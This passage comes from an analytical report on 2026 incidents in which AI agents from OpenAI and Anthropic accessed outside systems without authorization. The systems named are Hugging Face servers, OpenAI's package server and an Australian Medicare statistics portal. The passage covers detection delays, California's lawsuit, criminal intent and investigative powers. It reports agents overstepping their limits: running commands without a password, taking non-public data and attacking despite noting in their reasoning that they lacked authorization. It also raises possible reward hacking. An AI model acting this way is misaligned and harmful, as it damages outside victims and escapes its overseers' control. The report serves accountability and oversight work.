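The matching credentials showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The matching storage account and hostname were much stronger evidence, and OpenAI learned of those matches only by talking to Hugging Face.

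Detection also depended partly on luck. The July 19 alert came from the separate attacks on OpenAI's own machines, and without it OpenAI might not have examined the storage account for some time. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the hostname itself, but it had not publicly named OpenAI by then.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. OpenAI's dates are consistent with this, since the attack had been over for a week when OpenAI made the connection.

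Other victims waited longer to be notified. On July 28, 15 days after the attack ended, OpenAI said that its models had broken into four accounts at four services, and that it would "notify service owners directly". Some of those owners had presumably not yet heard from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government sites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation". The breach is therefore part of the same problem as the other cases, although it is unclear from that phrase whether this agent was being trained or evaluated.

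Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was only to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

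OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access.

This was a breach under the working definition, though apparently a mild one. It is harder to say whether it was also reward hacking. If the task was to find the best available data, the agent may have been doing the task as intended, but with data it had no right to take.

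OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Taken literally, that figure is several times the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched.

OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message in a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later, and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

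The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. But OpenAI had known for at least four weeks before it wrote, and the Hugging Face attack had already shown how much a victim needs prompt warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to Australian lawmakers on October 6 that the company had botched its handling of the incident.

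### How long the breaches went unrecognized

The table covers breaches with reasonably clear dates. Delays run from the start of the breach.

| Breach | Began | Developer recognized it | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | June 26 | July 5 (9 days) | July 6, when OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog |
| Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | July 20 (9 days) | July 20, though Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
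| OpenAI's own cluster | July 19 | July 19 (same day) | August, in OpenAI's technical report |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 (up to 54 days) | September 10 (83 days) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on an outsider's machine | January | August (about 7 months) | September, in Anthropic's public report (about 8 months) |

The two longest delays involved breaches that harmed only outsiders, and the developers found both only by reviewing old records. OpenAI noticed the others partly because agents were also disrupting or attacking its own systems, which it monitored.

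Developers can disclose a breach quickly once they know about it. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, dates Anthropic's first disclosure to July 30, about a week after the company began searching.

The table leaves out breaches nobody has found yet, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. Live monitoring should shorten the delay for new runs, but it can't find breaches in old ones.

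### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The suit relies on two state laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers the public. California says OpenAI created one by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

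The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models could find new software flaws and sometimes behaved destructively or deceptively to finish a task. In the Attorney General's account, OpenAI still removed the models' safeguards, tested them in an environment with exploitable weaknesses, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

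OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also couldn't have known about the particular flaws its agents would find.

California has the better argument, at least for July. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, it knew that agents had already taken over the package server through an unknown flaw. It was easy to predict that they might find another, though nobody could have predicted which one. California's argument is weaker for the first attempt in May, when an agent with a spreadsheet task attacked the server.

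Even if the attack was foreseeable, California still has to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive, or that they endangered the public enough to count as a nuisance. It therefore presents the attack as part of a pattern, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports Bonta's reference to "80 known incidents". Whether that number shows a public danger depends on how serious the incidents were. It would be strong evidence if they were all break-ins at outside companies, but not if agents had only left notes on an internal server.

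California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits may be hard to calculate, since the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never sold.

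OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, Meta and Google have had similar incidents, but that doesn't show that OpenAI took adequate precautions. The more common such incidents are, the harder it is to call one unexpected.

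The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. There is also an economic argument for this, which is that a developer that doesn't pay for its victims' losses will tend to spend too little on isolation, because it leaves those losses out when it estimates the cost of a breach.

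### Whose intent counts

A criminal case would probably be harder to bring. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and, for example, obtains information from it. An offence in Australia's Criminal Code similarly requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorized.

In an article on how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply to access by AI, Sparke Helmore notes that the Hugging Face attack took place without human intervention. That is the main difficulty for a prosecutor. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted to break into Hugging Face, and a court can't convict the agents that broke in, because they aren't people.

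At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that it wasn't authorized to attack Hugging Face. If an employee had written that and attacked anyway, a prosecutor would have strong evidence that the employee knew the access was unauthorized. Courts can sometimes attribute an employee's knowledge to a company, but a model isn't an employee, and it is unclear whether its written reasoning counts as knowledge in law.

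Some evidence points the other way. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. A lawyer defending a human who had done the same would emphasise that fact.

The Claude incidents raise a different problem because people did instruct the models to attack, but only fictional targets. Some offences require the attacker to know that the attack was unauthorized, so a human tester who honestly believed a client had authorized it might not have committed them, even after attacking the wrong company.

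Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they must show that someone violated it, which raises the same problem of intent. The act also bars such suits over negligent software design. A victim might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. California's claims likewise focus on what OpenAI did, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the attack.

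Privacy law doesn't fill the gap either, because much of it regulates whoever holds the data. Australia's Privacy Act, for instance, requires organizations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. If an agent stole personal information through a poorly secured website, the website's operator could face questions about its security while the agent's developer argued over intent.

### Who gets to investigate

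METR and Redwood Research conducted the fullest outside investigation so far, but they needed OpenAI's consent and covered only the dates and questions OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that often lets a company keep findings confidential.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes California's complaint, which says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is right, two nonprofits with no power to compel disclosure saw far more of the evidence than the state did. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

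The lawsuit may now become the closest thing to a compulsory investigation. If it goes ahead, California can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. However, OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice, and the case may settle first.

A coalition of 15 US states is also demanding transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The statement wrongly says that OpenAI had released the experimental model, which suggests that some officials knew little about the incident. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that it strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI has offered to help Australia develop ways for companies and governments to identify,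 disclose and respond to such incidents.

Disclosure rules would still leave the developer to investigate itself. In US aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. A similar body for AI would need the power to obtain transcripts and security records without the developer's consent.

A mandatory system would also need a way to learn about breaches that nobody has noticed. A plane crash is obvious, but the victim of the Medicare breach apparently didn't notice it for almost three months. If the reporting deadline began only when the developer discovered a breach, a developer that never searched its old transcripts would never have to report the breaches in them. The system would therefore have to require developers to search their records, or let investigators do it.
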